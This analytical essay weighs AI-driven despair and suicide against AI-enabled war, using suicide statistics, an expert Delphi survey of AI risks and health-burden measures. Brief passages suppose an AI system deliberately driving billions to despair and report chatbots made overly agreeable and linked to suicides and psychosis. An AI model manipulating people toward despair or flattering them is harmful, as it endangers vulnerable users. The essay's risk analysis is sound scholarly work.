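In the 1980s Greenland's capital, Nuuk, had one of the country's highest suicide rates, at more than 150 per 100,000. The rate there has since fallen to around 60, although Nuuk is the most modern place in Greenland. In remote East Greenland, which has few jobs or schools, the rate kept climbing, to about 300 in the late 1990s. (Only 3,100 people live there, so that is about nine deaths a year.) Modern life itself doesn't seem to be the cause. It may be worse to lose the old way of life and have no way into the new one, which is close to what some people fear from AI.

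### Upheavals that brought no rise

COVID-19 closed workplaces, separated families and made many more people depressed, and many experts feared a wave of suicides. John, Pirkis and colleagues (2022), in *Suicide Trends during the COVID-19 pandemic*, compared suicides in 21 countries between April and July 2020 with the number expected from earlier trends. They found no significant increase anywhere, and a decrease in 12 countries or regions. *Suicide rates before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* pooled figures up to June 2021 and found no significant change overall, though the rate rose by a third in Nepal and by 60 percent in Thailand. In Japan, suicides fell for three months and then increased, according to *Have Deaths of Despair Risen during the COVID-19 Pandemic?*.

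Communism also ended in Poland and what became the Czech Republic, and old industries closed there too. *Between ‘Pioneers’ of the Cardiovascular Revolution and Its ‘Late Followers’* shows that death rates in both countries fell fairly steadily through the 1990s, while Russia's rose and fell sharply. These figures cover deaths from all causes, so suicide rates may have changed differently. Still, the comparison suggests that the conditions surrounding an upheaval matter at least as much as the upheaval itself. Russia had a deeper social crisis, failing health care and plentiful cheap alcohol.

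The pandemic is a limited precedent for AI because people expected it to end, most kept their jobs or expected to get them back, and it gave them little reason to conclude that they were no longer needed.

### How far the rate would have to rise

IHME estimates that 746,000 people die by suicide each year, or about 9 per 100,000 in a world of 8.2 billion. Each increase of 1 per 100,000 would mean about 82,000 more deaths a year.

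| Outcome | Suicides per 100,000 a year | Multiple of today's rate | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million excess suicides in 5 years | 11.6 | 1.27 | The whole world in 1990 |
| 27 million excess suicides in 10 years | 42 | 4.6 | Russia in the 1990s |
| 75 million excess suicides in 10 years | 100 | 11 | Greenland since 1980 |
| A tenth of humanity in 5 years | 2,000 | 220 | None |

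Suicide has risen enough in some countries that a similar rise worldwide would reach the lowest catastrophe threshold, one million deaths. A worldwide rise of 27 percent would add about 201,000 suicides a year, or a million in five years. The United States had a larger percentage rise over two decades, and Russia had one more than twice as large in three years. The threshold is low enough that the world could reach it and still have a lower suicide rate than in 1990, when the rate was 14.9 per 100,000 by Weaver and colleagues' estimate.

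A slower rise would also cause a million extra deaths. If the global suicide rate rose 36 percent in even steps over twenty years, matching the total American increase, the extra deaths would pass one million in the twelfth year. If instead a tenth of humanity lost its purpose and nobody else was affected, the rate in that tenth would have to reach about 34 per 100,000 to produce a million extra deaths in five years, which is only slightly above the 2019 rate among white Americans without a degree.

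But no past upheaval raised suicide everywhere at once. While the American rate climbed, the Chinese, Indian or European rate could fall, and the world's total did fall. To cause even a 27 percent rise worldwide, AI would have to do harm in most large countries at the same time, or enormous harm in a few. A technology with more than a billion users could conceivably do this.

If the world's suicide rate rose to 100 per 100,000, roughly Greenland's level, 8.2 million people would die by suicide each year, about 7.5 million more than now. Over a decade, the additional deaths would total 75 million, slightly more than the 73 million deaths in the Second World War. Greenland's rate has been near or above this level for most of the years since 1980, so a society can live with such a rate for decades. But Greenland has only 56,000 people, and small populations produce more extreme rates than large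 ones because one bad set of circumstances can affect nearly everyone in them. Russia, the worst case among the large countries considered here, reached less than half of Greenland's average. For the whole world to reach Greenland's level, almost every country would have to suffer the equivalent of Greenland's misfortunes.

No recorded suicide rate comes close to the highest threshold. To lose a tenth of humanity in five years, 164 million people a year would have to die by suicide, or one person in fifty. That is five times the rate among young men in Greenland, the worst-affected group in any of these studies, and it would have to hold across the whole population, including old women and small children. Suicide rates don't have the heavy tail that war deaths do. Even in Russia, the peak was less than five times today's world rate.

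Whether suicide deaths count as a catastrophe depends heavily on the period over which they are counted. At a suicide rate of 100 per 100,000 a year, a population would lose 0.1% of its people each year and about a tenth in a century. Something similar has already happened in Greenland, where a tenth of all deaths between 1970 and 2018 were suicides. Someone who counts deaths over centuries might call that a catastrophe on the largest scale, but it would not meet most definitions because births continued and the population survived.

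The totals are much higher if they include other forms of self-destruction. If deaths of despair rose worldwide by as much as they did among middle-aged white Americans up to 2013, an extra three million people would die each year. The estimated seven million excess deaths after the Soviet collapse equaled about 2.4 percent of the Soviet population, and the same share of humanity today would be nearly 200 million people. This is the nearest precedent for a death toll approaching the highest threshold, but emotional harm caused only part of it. Hospitals also deteriorated, infections spread and people became poor. The figure also depends on how many people would have died without the collapse, which nobody can observe. Still, it suggests that a social breakdown would kill many more people through illness and neglect than through suicide.

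### What holds the rate down, and whether AI could change it

Very few people in despair take their own lives, even in terrible conditions. In Greenland's worst years, fewer than two people in every thousand did. The pandemic made tens of millions of people depressed with no visible effect on the world's suicide rate. So an AI that made half of humanity miserable might still leave the rate within its past range.

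Governments can also lower the suicide rate. It fell by nearly 40 percent in two years during Gorbachev's anti-alcohol campaign. In the United States, unemployment insurance and strong local ties seem to reduce the harm from automation, according to Venkataramani, Bair and O'Brien in *Economic Opportunity, Drug Overdose Mortality, and Disability*. But laid-off workers die at higher rates for years even in countries with generous welfare, according to the research on plant closures reviewed in *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*.

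Recovery is often unplanned. Russia's suicide rate had fallen to 23.5 per 100,000 by 2010. *The Huge Reduction in Adult Male Mortality in Belarus and Russia* found that alcohol-related deaths there began to decline before the main measures against drinking took effect. In the Baltic states, which went through the same collapse, life expectancy recovered within a few years, according to *The burden of disease in Russia from 1980 to 2016*. People found other jobs, and their children grew up taking the new world for granted. But Greenland shows that recovery can take fifty years or more.

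AI might weaken some of these limits. When a car plant closes, its workers can retrain or move, and people elsewhere still earn wages and pay the taxes that fund unemployment benefits. If machines could do nearly every job, displaced workers would have few other jobs to go to. Pierce and Schott suggest that the China shock was so damaging because it was both abrupt and lasting, and a shock from AI could be more abrupt and last longer. People in despair also often survive because a friend notices, which may happen less if their friends spend their evenings with chatbots.

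Other features of AI would reduce the risk of suicide. A country in which machines did most of the work would be rich enough to support everyone if its government chose to. Losing a job might also hurt less if everybody else had lost theirs. Case and Deaton argue that Americans without degrees are tormented partly by the belief that other people succeeded on merit while they failed. Nobody would need to see themselves as a failure in this way if a machine had outdone everyone. And a chatbot that recognises danger and responds well is available when friends are asleep.

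It seems possible that AI could make a rise in suicide more widespread and longer-lasting than any before it. A rise like Russia's in many countries at once is imaginable, and one like Greenland's is just about imaginable. Nothing in the record shows how lost work or loneliness could lead one person in fifty to suicide every year. An AI system might conceivably do it by talking to billions of people and deliberately driving them to despair. But if a government at war used such a system against its enemy, the deaths would count as deaths from technological warfare.

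## How experts rank the two dangers when asked directly

Reviews of AI risk usually list dangers without ranking them. The International AI Safety Report, for instance, covers everything from biased algorithms to a catastrophic loss of control over AI. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) instead asked 272 specialists how much harm each of 24 AI risks would do by 2030. The specialists ranked weapons and cyberattacks near the top for severity and put dependence on AI 20th.

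Taken at face value, this strongly supports the view that war is the larger danger. But the experts' scale did not include despair, and it could count an expensive wave of cybercrime as a catastrophe.

### How the experts gave their answers

The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds, see each other's anonymous answers and may revise their own. The first round took place in September 2025. In October and November, the researchers showed everyone the spread of answers and the reasons behind them. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

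For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Putting 20 points on "catastrophic" meant giving a 20 percent chance of catastrophe within five years. The experts did this once assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and again assuming that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk. The researchers deliberately didn't specify those efforts, so experts may have had very different policies in mind.

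The researchers also calculated an average severity for each risk, on a scale from 1 for negligible harm to 5 for catastrophic harm. MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, gives an example on its page *Severity × Likelihood*. A risk with a 20 percent chance of negligible harm, 30 percent of minor, 30 percent of substantial, 15 percent of severe and 5 percent of catastrophic has an average severity of 2.55.

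These five risks had the highest averages:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) | With mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
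| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5 to 10% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to cause harm, such as an army with autonomous drones or a terrorist designing a pathogen. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI that can do such things, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or the AI's own goals. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems.

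The risk closest to mass emotional harm, "overreliance and unsafe use", ranked 20th. It refers to people trusting AI so much that they come to depend on it emotionally or materially. A related risk, "loss of human agency and autonomy", covers people who hand their decisions to AI and end up feeling disempowered or unable to shape a fulfilling life.

The gap between first and 20th place may be modest. The top five averages differ by only 0.05, and Saeri and colleagues report that scores across the risks clustered around 3, or "substantial". The experts also gave every risk, including overreliance, at least a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe even with mitigation. Without mitigation, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance.

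Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these chances as if the risks were independent, because the risks are probably correlated. Eighteen independent risks of 10 percent each would give an 85 percent chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. But a single war could involve dangerous capabilities, a race between states and false information, and so count under several headings.

Averaging the levels also makes war look milder than it should. Suppose one risk is certain to do substantial harm, while another is equally likely to do negligible or catastrophic harm. Both have an average severity of 3, but if the harm is measured in deaths, the first kills at most 99 people, while the second has a 50 percent chance of killing more than a million. War resembles the second risk, because a few enormous wars account for most of the deaths. The chance of catastrophe is a better guide to the danger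 of war than the average severity.

### A severity table without despair

The experts rated severity using a table that MIT FutureTech reproduces on the study's website. The table describes each severity level for ten kinds of harm: physical harm, damage to infrastructure, damage to property, financial loss, environmental damage, toxic content, discrimination, and harm to rights, democracy and privacy. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts were to score it by the most severe one.

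None of the ten is psychological. Saeri and colleagues write that they wanted a scale to cover physical, psychological, financial and societal harm, but the table they adapted from earlier frameworks has no column for psychological harm.

Suppose AI leaves 50 million people lonely and depressed for a decade, but nearly all of them survive and keep working. An expert who followed the table closely would have almost nowhere to record this. She might interpret the column on rights broadly enough to include it, or rate the harm at a low level because few people had died.

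Saeri and colleagues ran into this problem with another risk, the possible mistreatment of AI systems that can suffer. The table had no place for harm to AI, so they told experts to adapt the column on human rights. Many experts found this difficult. The researchers left the results out of their main figures and cautioned that the low ratings didn't mean the risk was unimportant. The same caution applies less strongly to emotional harm, because the table does cover the deaths and lost earnings that despair can cause.

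Despair could fairly easily reach the top level, catastrophe, through financial losses, since the threshold is $100 billion. One expert pointed out that a million software engineers on $100,000 salaries would lose that much if AI put them out of work for a year. Similarly, if AI left a million people too depressed to work and each lost $20,000 a year, their losses would reach $100 billion in five years. An expert who reasoned this way could have rated overreliance as a potential catastrophe without expecting any suicides.

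Probably few experts were thinking of emotional harm when they rated the severity of overreliance. In the published comments, one expert gives the example of lawyers who submitted court briefs containing material that AI had invented, which could cost $10,000 a case. This harm comes from trusting AI too much, but it has nothing to do with despair. The category mixes emotional dependence with ordinary carelessness, so its rank would be a poor measure of emotional harm even if the table had the right column.

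### The expert who expected more suicides

One expert did mention suicide when rating the loss of human agency, writing that people will increasingly depend on AI for emotional support, "potentially leading to a spike in suicides", particularly among the young. The expert added that people in some industries may lose their sense of purpose, which could lead them to harm themselves or others.

The expert gave this a 10 percent chance of causing severe harm, the level below catastrophe. Severe harm covers anything from about a hundred casualties to a million deaths, so the forecast could mean a small local cluster or a global disaster. Even 600 extra suicides a year in the United States, too few to stand out in national statistics, would count as severe. A catastrophe means more than a million deaths, which would require the worldwide suicide rate to stay about 27 percent higher for five years.

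Another expert gave the loss of human agency a 10 percent chance of catastrophe because of worries about gradual disempowerment and values becoming locked in. This expert didn't mention suicide.

### What the 21 percent for weapons measures

The 21 percent chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks covers financial losses as well as war, because large enough losses count as a catastrophe even if nobody dies. One expert argued that AI-assisted cyberattacks already cost well over $20 billion a year, or more than $100 billion over five years. If that is right, a catastrophe by this definition is nearly certain.

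A few such answers would raise the average a lot. Eighty-four experts claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks. If eight of them had given catastrophe 100 percent because of the cost of cybercrime, they would have contributed almost 10 of the 21 percentage points. The number eight is hypothetical, but it shows how little readers can learn about deaths from the published average.

The financial threshold is also much easier to reach than the one for deaths. Treating $100 billion as equivalent to a million deaths implies that a life is worth $100,000. US government agencies typically value preventing a death at more than $10 million, which would make $100 billion equivalent to fewer than 10,000 deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not match. They originally set the financial one at $10 billion but raised it after testers pointed out that it was too low, since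 some risks already did more damage than that every year.

Experts also discussed the effects of war under other headings. One, commenting on dangerous capabilities, estimated that AI-enhanced drones had caused between 1,000 and 100,000 additional casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Another put the chance of catastrophe from "governance failure" at 40 percent, partly because states might secretly develop autonomous weapons that threaten people far from any battlefield.

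Like the danger from warfare, emotional harm is spread across several risk categories. One expert rating competitive dynamics mentioned suicides linked to chatbots, arguing that companies competing for users make chatbots too agreeable. Another mentioned chatbot-related psychosis in the false information category. Comparing only the ratings for weapons and overreliance therefore leaves out part of each danger.

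The effect of mitigation is also hard to interpret. The fall from 21 to 12 percent for weapons and cyberattacks could mean that experts think sensible policies would prevent nearly half of these catastrophes. But a high estimate also has more room to fall. One expert noticed that estimates for overreliance had dropped by about five points and wondered whether people were choosing round numbers.

### Who was answering

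Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, except in a final question about their top concerns. Expertise in weapons and cyberattacks was claimed by 84 experts, in overreliance by 111, and in the loss of human agency by 127. These panels overlapped but weren't identical, so if people who study weapons are more pessimistic than people who study chatbots, weapons would rank higher even if the two risks were equal.

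Participants needed at least two years of relevant work on AI or at least three substantial contributions to AI risk research. They didn't need to know anything about psychiatry or military strategy, though psychiatrists might have had a better idea of how often dependence turns into lasting illness, and generals of how wars escalate.

Of the people invited through channels the researchers could track, 20 percent completed the survey. People who agree to answer a long survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it, which would probably raise their estimates for most risks. This may affect how the risks rank less than it affects the size of the estimates.

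### The one question that everyone answered

At the end, the researchers showed every expert all 24 risks and asked which three they were most concerned would cause harm over the next five years. This was the closest the study came to a direct comparison, because everyone chose from the same list without having to use the severity table.

Experts chose weapons and cyberattacks most often (26.8 percent), followed by power centralisation (23.5 percent) and disinformation and influence (22.1 percent). Dangerous capabilities and the loss of consensus reality each got 21.6 percent. Overreliance came eighth, 12 places higher than in the severity ranking.

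If every expert had picked three risks at random, each risk would have appeared on 12.5 percent of the lists. Weapons and cyberattacks appeared about twice as often as that, but nearly three quarters of the experts left them out, so the experts were far from agreeing that war was the main danger.

Saeri and colleagues suggest two reasons why overreliance ranked so much higher on this question. It may be unusually familiar to people who don't study it, or experts may care about effects that the severity table leaves out. A third possibility is that the question asked about harm in general, so a very likely but moderate harm could rank as high as an unlikely catastrophe.

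One expert chose overreliance for a different reason. This expert set aside risks that governments and companies would probably fix and looked for harms that would be hard to reverse, choosing overreliance because it "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing". Defenders of the despair argument likewise fear that people won't notice the damage until it is hard to undo. But the expert also chose dangerous capabilities, including AI's ability to carry out cyber operations, so these choices hardly show that the expert ranks despair above war.

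The result for consensus reality may be better evidence for the despair argument. The study defines this risk as personalised misinformation that isolates people in bubbles and undermines their shared reality, which is close to Lanier's fear that people will stop understanding one another. Experts chose it almost as often as weapons. It overlaps only partly with emotional harm, though, because people can be badly misinformed without being unhappy.

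The five-year limit probably lowers emotional harm's position in both rankings. An expert who expected the damage to come a generation later, as it did in Greenland, would have had no reason to score it highly for 2030. The limit also excludes later wars, but a war can kill millions within a year of starting.

### Why forecasting tournaments give much lower figures

Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 percent, according to Saeri and colleagues. Even the highest figure is a sixtieth of the 21 percent the experts gave for weapons and cyberattacks. But the tournaments' threshold for a catastrophe was about 800 million deaths, while the Delphi study's was a million.

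The different thresholds could explain much of the gap. Under Richardson's law of war sizes, with researchers' estimated exponents, wars at least 800 times as deadly are 1 to 4 percent as common. If the 21 percent forecast covered only wars that kill a million people, the chance of one that killed 800 million would be about 0.2 to 0.7 percent, a range that includes the highest tournament figure.

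This is only a rough check, because the 21 percent includes financial losses and the tournament questions covered AI as a whole. It also doesn't explain the lowest tournament figure, which is at least twenty times smaller than the check would predict. Some of the remaining gap may come from who answered, since specialists often give higher chances of extreme outcomes than forecasters with a record of accuracy do.

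Saeri and colleagues also describe their results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". This is a loose standard, because a platform forecast of 2 percent would count as consistent with an expert estimate of 20 percent.

When the threshold is raised to 800 million deaths, war still has a small chance of reaching it, while suicide has almost none. Someone who cares mainly about the largest disasters therefore has a good reason to rank war first, whatever the experts thought about overreliance.

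A lower threshold helps much less in choosing among the risks. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, argues that a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable under most established frameworks. Those cited by Saeri and colleagues include American dam safety guidelines. By that standard, three quarters of the risks on the list are intolerable, so a government that followed it would still have to decide where to start.

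### Asking about the mind

Another survey, Elon University's *Technology experts worry about the future of being human*, did cover psychological effects. More than 300 technology experts considered how AI would change 12 human traits and abilities by 2035. They expected mostly negative change in nine, including mental well-being, sense of agency, and sense of identity and purpose.

These answers show that experts expect emotional harm when asked about it. The answers don't show how severe it will be, because a slight decline in well-being and widespread despair would both count as negative change. The survey's list of human traits also can't be used to compare such harm with a war.

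A fairer comparison would add a column for mental health to the Delphi study's table, but the result would depend heavily on the threshold for a catastrophe. If the threshold were 10 million additional people with depression, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations among a billion users would exceed it by adding about 19 million, and experts might consider a catastrophe from chatbots quite likely. The same shift would fall far short of a threshold of 100 million.

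Neither number is obviously right. To put 10 million cases of depression in the same row as a million deaths, the researchers would have to decide that ten cases are as bad as one death. They would also have to say how long the depression lasts, since ten people who recover within a month lose far less than ten who are ill for life.

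## How suffering is weighed against death

Health statisticians have a figure for how many cases of depression are as bad as one death. Governments pay for ambulances and psychiatric clinics out of the same budget, so they want a single unit for comparing them. The usual unit is the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is a year of healthy life lost.

For a death, statisticians count the years the person could still have expected to live. *Global, regional, and national burden of 12 mental disorders in 204 countries* (2022) explains that the GBD study takes that number from a standard table based on the lowest death rates in any large population. A woman's death at 35 therefore counts as the same number of lost years in Sudan as in Switzerland. For an illness, statisticians multiply the time spent ill by a disability weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death). Moderate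 depression has a weight of 0.396, so five years of it equal about two DALYs.

### Where the 0.396 comes from

Ten health experts set the original weights in the 1990s by rating 483 conditions, according to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*. Critics objected to letting so few people decide, and later versions use the answers of more than 60,000 members of the public. Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues (2015) combined surveys from nine countries with an open online survey in *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study*. Each respondent read short descriptions of two people and said which was healthier. The more respondents agree, the further apart the two conditions probably are in severity, so a statistical model could turn their choices into distances between conditions.

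Mild depression received a weight of 0.145 and severe depression 0.658. Respondents rated moderate depression about as bad as losing both arms without treatment (0.383), and severe depression as somewhat worse than dying of cancer without medication (0.569). *Updated trends in the global prevalence and burden of mental disorders, 1990–2023* still uses these surveys for its 2023 estimates.

Survey respondents judged which person was healthier, not which was suffering more. None of the 235 conditions was loneliness or loss of purpose, so a man who feels that nobody needs him adds nothing to the total if he is in perfect health.

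Comparing two illnesses can't show how far either is from death, so researchers also asked people to compare programmes that save lives with programmes that prevent illness. The European answers to these questions seemed invalid, so Salomon and colleagues relied on an earlier online survey. Of the people who took it, 93 percent had higher education, and many had heard of it through journals, scientific meetings or the researchers' own contacts. *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* borrowed the same link to death, partly because such questions work poorly in online surveys. Comparing emotional harm from AI with catastrophic warfare depends most on how depression is weighed against death, and that weighting has the weakest evidence.

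Small changes in wording can greatly change a disability weight. The weight for complete hearing loss rose from 0.033 to 0.215 once the description mentioned difficulty communicating with other people. Mental health specialists wrote the descriptions of depression, according to *Burden of Depressive Disorders by Country, Sex, Age, and Year*, and different specialists might have led to a different weight. Weights also vary between countries. In *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?*, about a quarter of the Japanese weights differed from the global ones by more than a factor of two. It is mildly reassuring that the global weight for moderate depression falls within the range given by patients themselves. *Patients’ Self-Reported Disability Weights of Top-Ranking Diseases in Thailand* gives average weights for major depression of 0.316 to 0.539, depending on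 the method.

### A million deaths in years of depression

Suppose a war kills a million people who are 35 on average and would otherwise have lived to 85. They lose 50 million years of life. Dividing by the weight for moderate depression, 0.396, gives about 126 million years of moderate depression, or 25 million people depressed for five years. The weight's margin of error is 0.267 to 0.531, so the answer could be from 19 million to 37 million people.

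Twenty-five million is about a tenth of the 236 million people who have major depression today, but many of those people have a milder form. The GBD study attributes 47.5 million DALYs a year to major depression, or about 0.2 per person, which is half the weight for a moderate case. If the new cases were as severe as today's average, 50 million of them lasting five years would equal a million deaths.

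Something similar may have happened recently. Major depression is estimated to affect roughly 46 million more people than in 2019, and five years of that increase would account for nearly as many disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) as a million deaths at age 35.

By this measure, depression already does more damage than war in an ordinary year. Together with dysthymia, it accounts for about 56 million DALYs a year. The 244,600 deaths from organised violence in 2025 account for about 12 million, assuming 50 years of life lost per death. That estimate leaves out wounds, hunger and grief.

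A very large war, however, would do more harm than widespread depression. The 73 million deaths of the Second World War would come to about 3.7 billion disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), as much as 65 years of worldwide depression at today's level. To match the death of a tenth of humanity, half of everyone alive would have to be moderately depressed for 25 years, which is far beyond anything on record.

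### The same sum in life satisfaction

The disability weight of an illness mostly reflects the opinions of people who don't have it. *The elephant in the bednet* (Plant, McGuire and Dupret, 2022) cites a Swedish study of elderly people that used similar weights from the QALY, a related measure that allows for conditions worse than death. By those weights, 1.8 percent of the people had a condition worse than death, yet 45 percent of that group said they were happy or fairly happy.

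WELLBYs avoid this problem by asking people how satisfied they are with their own lives, from 0 to 10. Losing one point for one year costs one WELLBY. To value a death in the same unit, researchers also need the neutral point, the level at which life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Dupret and Plant (2026), in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, give a formula that, without its terms for grief and for discounting later years, comes to this:

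WELLBYs lost = (life satisfaction − neutral point) × years of life lost

The average person's life satisfaction was about 5.14 in 2020, according to *Global life satisfaction distribution*. We assume moderate depression lowers it by two points. We chose two points because that is about 0.39 of 5.14, which keeps depression roughly as bad as it was in the DALY calculation, so only the neutral point changes the answer.

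| Neutral point | Where it comes from | WELLBYs lost per death at 35 | People depressed for five years who equal a million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Bottom of the scale | 257 | 25.7 million |
| 0.56 | Survey in Ghana and Kenya | 229 | 22.9 million |
| 2 | Small British survey | 157 | 15.7 million |
| 2.82 | Average of eight estimates | 116 | 11.6 million |
| 5 | Middle of the scale | 7 | 0.7 million |

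If the neutral point is set at 0, the result is almost the same as in DALYs. If it is set at 5, one death counts for less than one person's five-year depression. Raising the neutral point lowers the value assigned to a life but doesn't change the weight of each lost point of wellbeing, so it always strengthens the case that despair is the larger danger.

A neutral point at either end of the range is hard to defend. If it is 0, even a life of constant agony isn't bad, because the scale has no negative scores. If it is 5, extending the lives of the many people who report 4 or less would be bad. Any number in between looks arbitrary, and surveys haven't settled it. UK Treasury guidance cites a neutral point of 2, from an unpublished survey of 75 people. In a pilot reported in *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?*, by Samuelsson, Dupret and colleagues, respondents put the point where life stops being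 worth living at 1.26 on average, and the point where satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance at 5.30. With a neutral point of 5.30, the death of an average person would count as a small gain, which is a good reason to distrust that figure for this purpose.

More plausible values for the neutral point also have troubling results. Plant and colleagues put average life satisfaction in Rwanda at around 3. With a neutral point of 2.82, a death there would count as a loss of 9 WELLBYs, compared with 116 for the average person in the world, so deaths in a war in Rwanda would count for very little. The formula also undervalues a depressed person's life if it assumes their present satisfaction will last, because most episodes of depression end.

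The WELLBY also assumes that every step on the scale is the same size. Fabian et al. (2024) describe the criticism that the step from 3 to 4 may differ in size from the step from 5 to 6, and that assuming different step sizes can reverse the results of many studies. If the lower steps are larger, depression is worse than these figures suggest.

### Bednets and therapy

Charity donors face a small version of the choice between preventing despair and preventing war. Plant and colleagues compared the Against Malaria Foundation, whose bednets save lives, with StrongMinds, which treats depression with group therapy. With a neutral point of 0, preventing a death at age 20 gains 247 WELLBYs, and bednets do slightly more good per dollar than therapy. Therapy does more than ten times as much good per dollar as bednets if the neutral point is 5. Across all their assumptions, the results range from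 bednets being 1.3 times as good as therapy to therapy being 12 times as good as bednets. The Happier Lives Institute, which published the report, has since revised its estimates for the charities, but the neutral point matters as much as before.

These ratios show that two donors could agree on every fact about the charities and still rank them in opposite order. Because the ratios measure good done per dollar, they don't show whether malaria or depression is the larger problem.

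The results also depend on why death is bad. Under deprivationism, the simplest account, death is bad because the person loses their future, so the youngest lose most. The time-relative interest account gives less weight to the death of a small child, who has little psychological connection to the adult they would become. If that connection is complete only at 15, the death of a five-year-old counts as 21 lost years instead of 65. The choice of account therefore matters when estimating the harm of a war that starves children, but it hardly changes the estimate for a war between armies of adults.

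Epicurus argued that death can't be bad for the person who dies, because they no longer exist, though few philosophers go that far. On his view, a war's deaths matter only because of the suffering of dying and the effects on other people. Plant and colleagues put the upper bound for grief at about 7 WELLBYs per death. At that rate, the grief from a million deaths would be as bad as about 700,000 people being depressed for five years.

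### Small losses to a billion people

DALYs and WELLBYs differ most when a harm is slight but widespread. Suppose AI made a billion users worse off by 0.1 standard deviations, enough to put about 19 million more of them above the cutoff for depression. If each additional case counted as 0.2 DALYs a year, the yearly harm would equal that of about 76,000 deaths at age 35.

The same shift produces a far larger loss when measured in WELLBYs. Plant and colleagues use a standard deviation of 2.17 points for life satisfaction, so each user would lose about a fifth of a point, and all users together would lose 217 million WELLBYs a year. That equals about 840,000 deaths with a neutral point of 0, and 1.9 million with a neutral point of 2.82. The total is larger because it includes everyone who became slightly less satisfied without becoming ill. It also assumes that an effect on depression carries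 over fully to life satisfaction, which may not be true.

Many people would refuse to add up losses in this way. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician who is trapped in a television station and in severe pain. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match being broadcast to millions. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue him no matter how many people are watching. If he is right, a fifth of a point for each of a billion people can't outweigh a million deaths. But his example doesn't count against adding up cases of severe depression, which is much worse than missing a football match.

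### Whether extinction is far worse than any other war

None of these sums gives special weight to the last survivors. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite. Today 1 percent of humanity would be 82 million people, about as many as live in Germany, and their descendants could rebuild. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, so extinction could prevent nearly all of human history.

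If humanity lasted only another million years at its present size, roughly 100 trillion more people would be born. Superforecasters gave a 0.01 percent chance that an engineered pathogen would wipe out humanity by 2100. On Parfit's view, even that chance amounts to an expected loss of 10 billion future lives, far more than any other figure here.

One reply is that people who never exist miss nothing and have no claim to be born. The philosopher Jan Narveson argued that we should make people happy but have no duty to create happy people. On this view, extinction would be about 1 percent worse than the war that kills 99 percent, because it would kill 82 million more people. But if possible people have no claims, it is hard to explain why it would be wrong to create a child certain to live in agony. Most people are sure it would be wrong, so those who accept Narveson's view need a reason to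 count future misery but not future happiness.

Parfit's argument supports ranking war as the worse catastrophe only to the extent that a war could kill everyone, so it applies mainly to engineered pathogens and to wars far worse than any so far. It could also support ranking mass despair as worse, but only if people permanently gave up all science, art and moral progress. Parfit thought extinction would be terrible partly because it would end these, so a population that gave them up forever would lose much of what he hoped to protect.

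### Priority for the worst suffering

Some philosophers think relieving extreme suffering matters more than adding to happiness or extending good lives. Karl Popper argued that a person in pain makes a direct appeal for help, while someone already doing well makes no similar appeal for more happiness. On this view, a life in agony can be worse than a good life cut short.

Disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) can't represent an illness as worse than death, because no disability weight exceeds 1, the value for death. A scale from 0 to 10 may also be too narrow to capture extreme suffering. If the worst experiences are a hundred times as intense as mild ones, a drop from 2 to 1 could represent a greater increase in suffering than all the other one-point drops combined.

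R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that someone who cared only about reducing suffering would have to approve of a ruler who painlessly killed everyone. Few people accept that conclusion, but it is reasonable to give extra weight to the worst suffering while also valuing good lives.

Giving extra weight to extreme suffering strengthens the case that mass emotional harm is worse than war if AI causes severe depression or psychosis in large numbers of people, but adds little if AI makes a billion people slightly lonelier. War also causes extreme suffering, through burns, hunger and torture, and leaves many survivors mentally ill. Only a war that killed people instantly and left few mourners would look mild on this view.

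### Contented people without a purpose

In a mild version of what Yampolskiy calls ikigai risk, machines do all the work and nobody needs anything from anybody else, but people play games, eat well, sleep soundly, and all report a life satisfaction of 8. This outcome would add no DALYs, and measured in WELLBYs it would be a great improvement on today's average life satisfaction of 5.14.

Whether these people have been harmed depends on what makes a life go well. They haven't been harmed if happiness is all that matters, or if what matters is how people judge their own lives, as long as they judge them good. Dupret and Plant suggest that on the second view, it may also be up to each person to set their own neutral point.

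Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains the best-known argument that a contented life can be missing something. He imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. He thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things, not just feel as if they had. The refusal may partly reflect fear of an unfamiliar machine. The parallel is also inexact, because people in the contented world really do have friends and win games, although no one depends on them.

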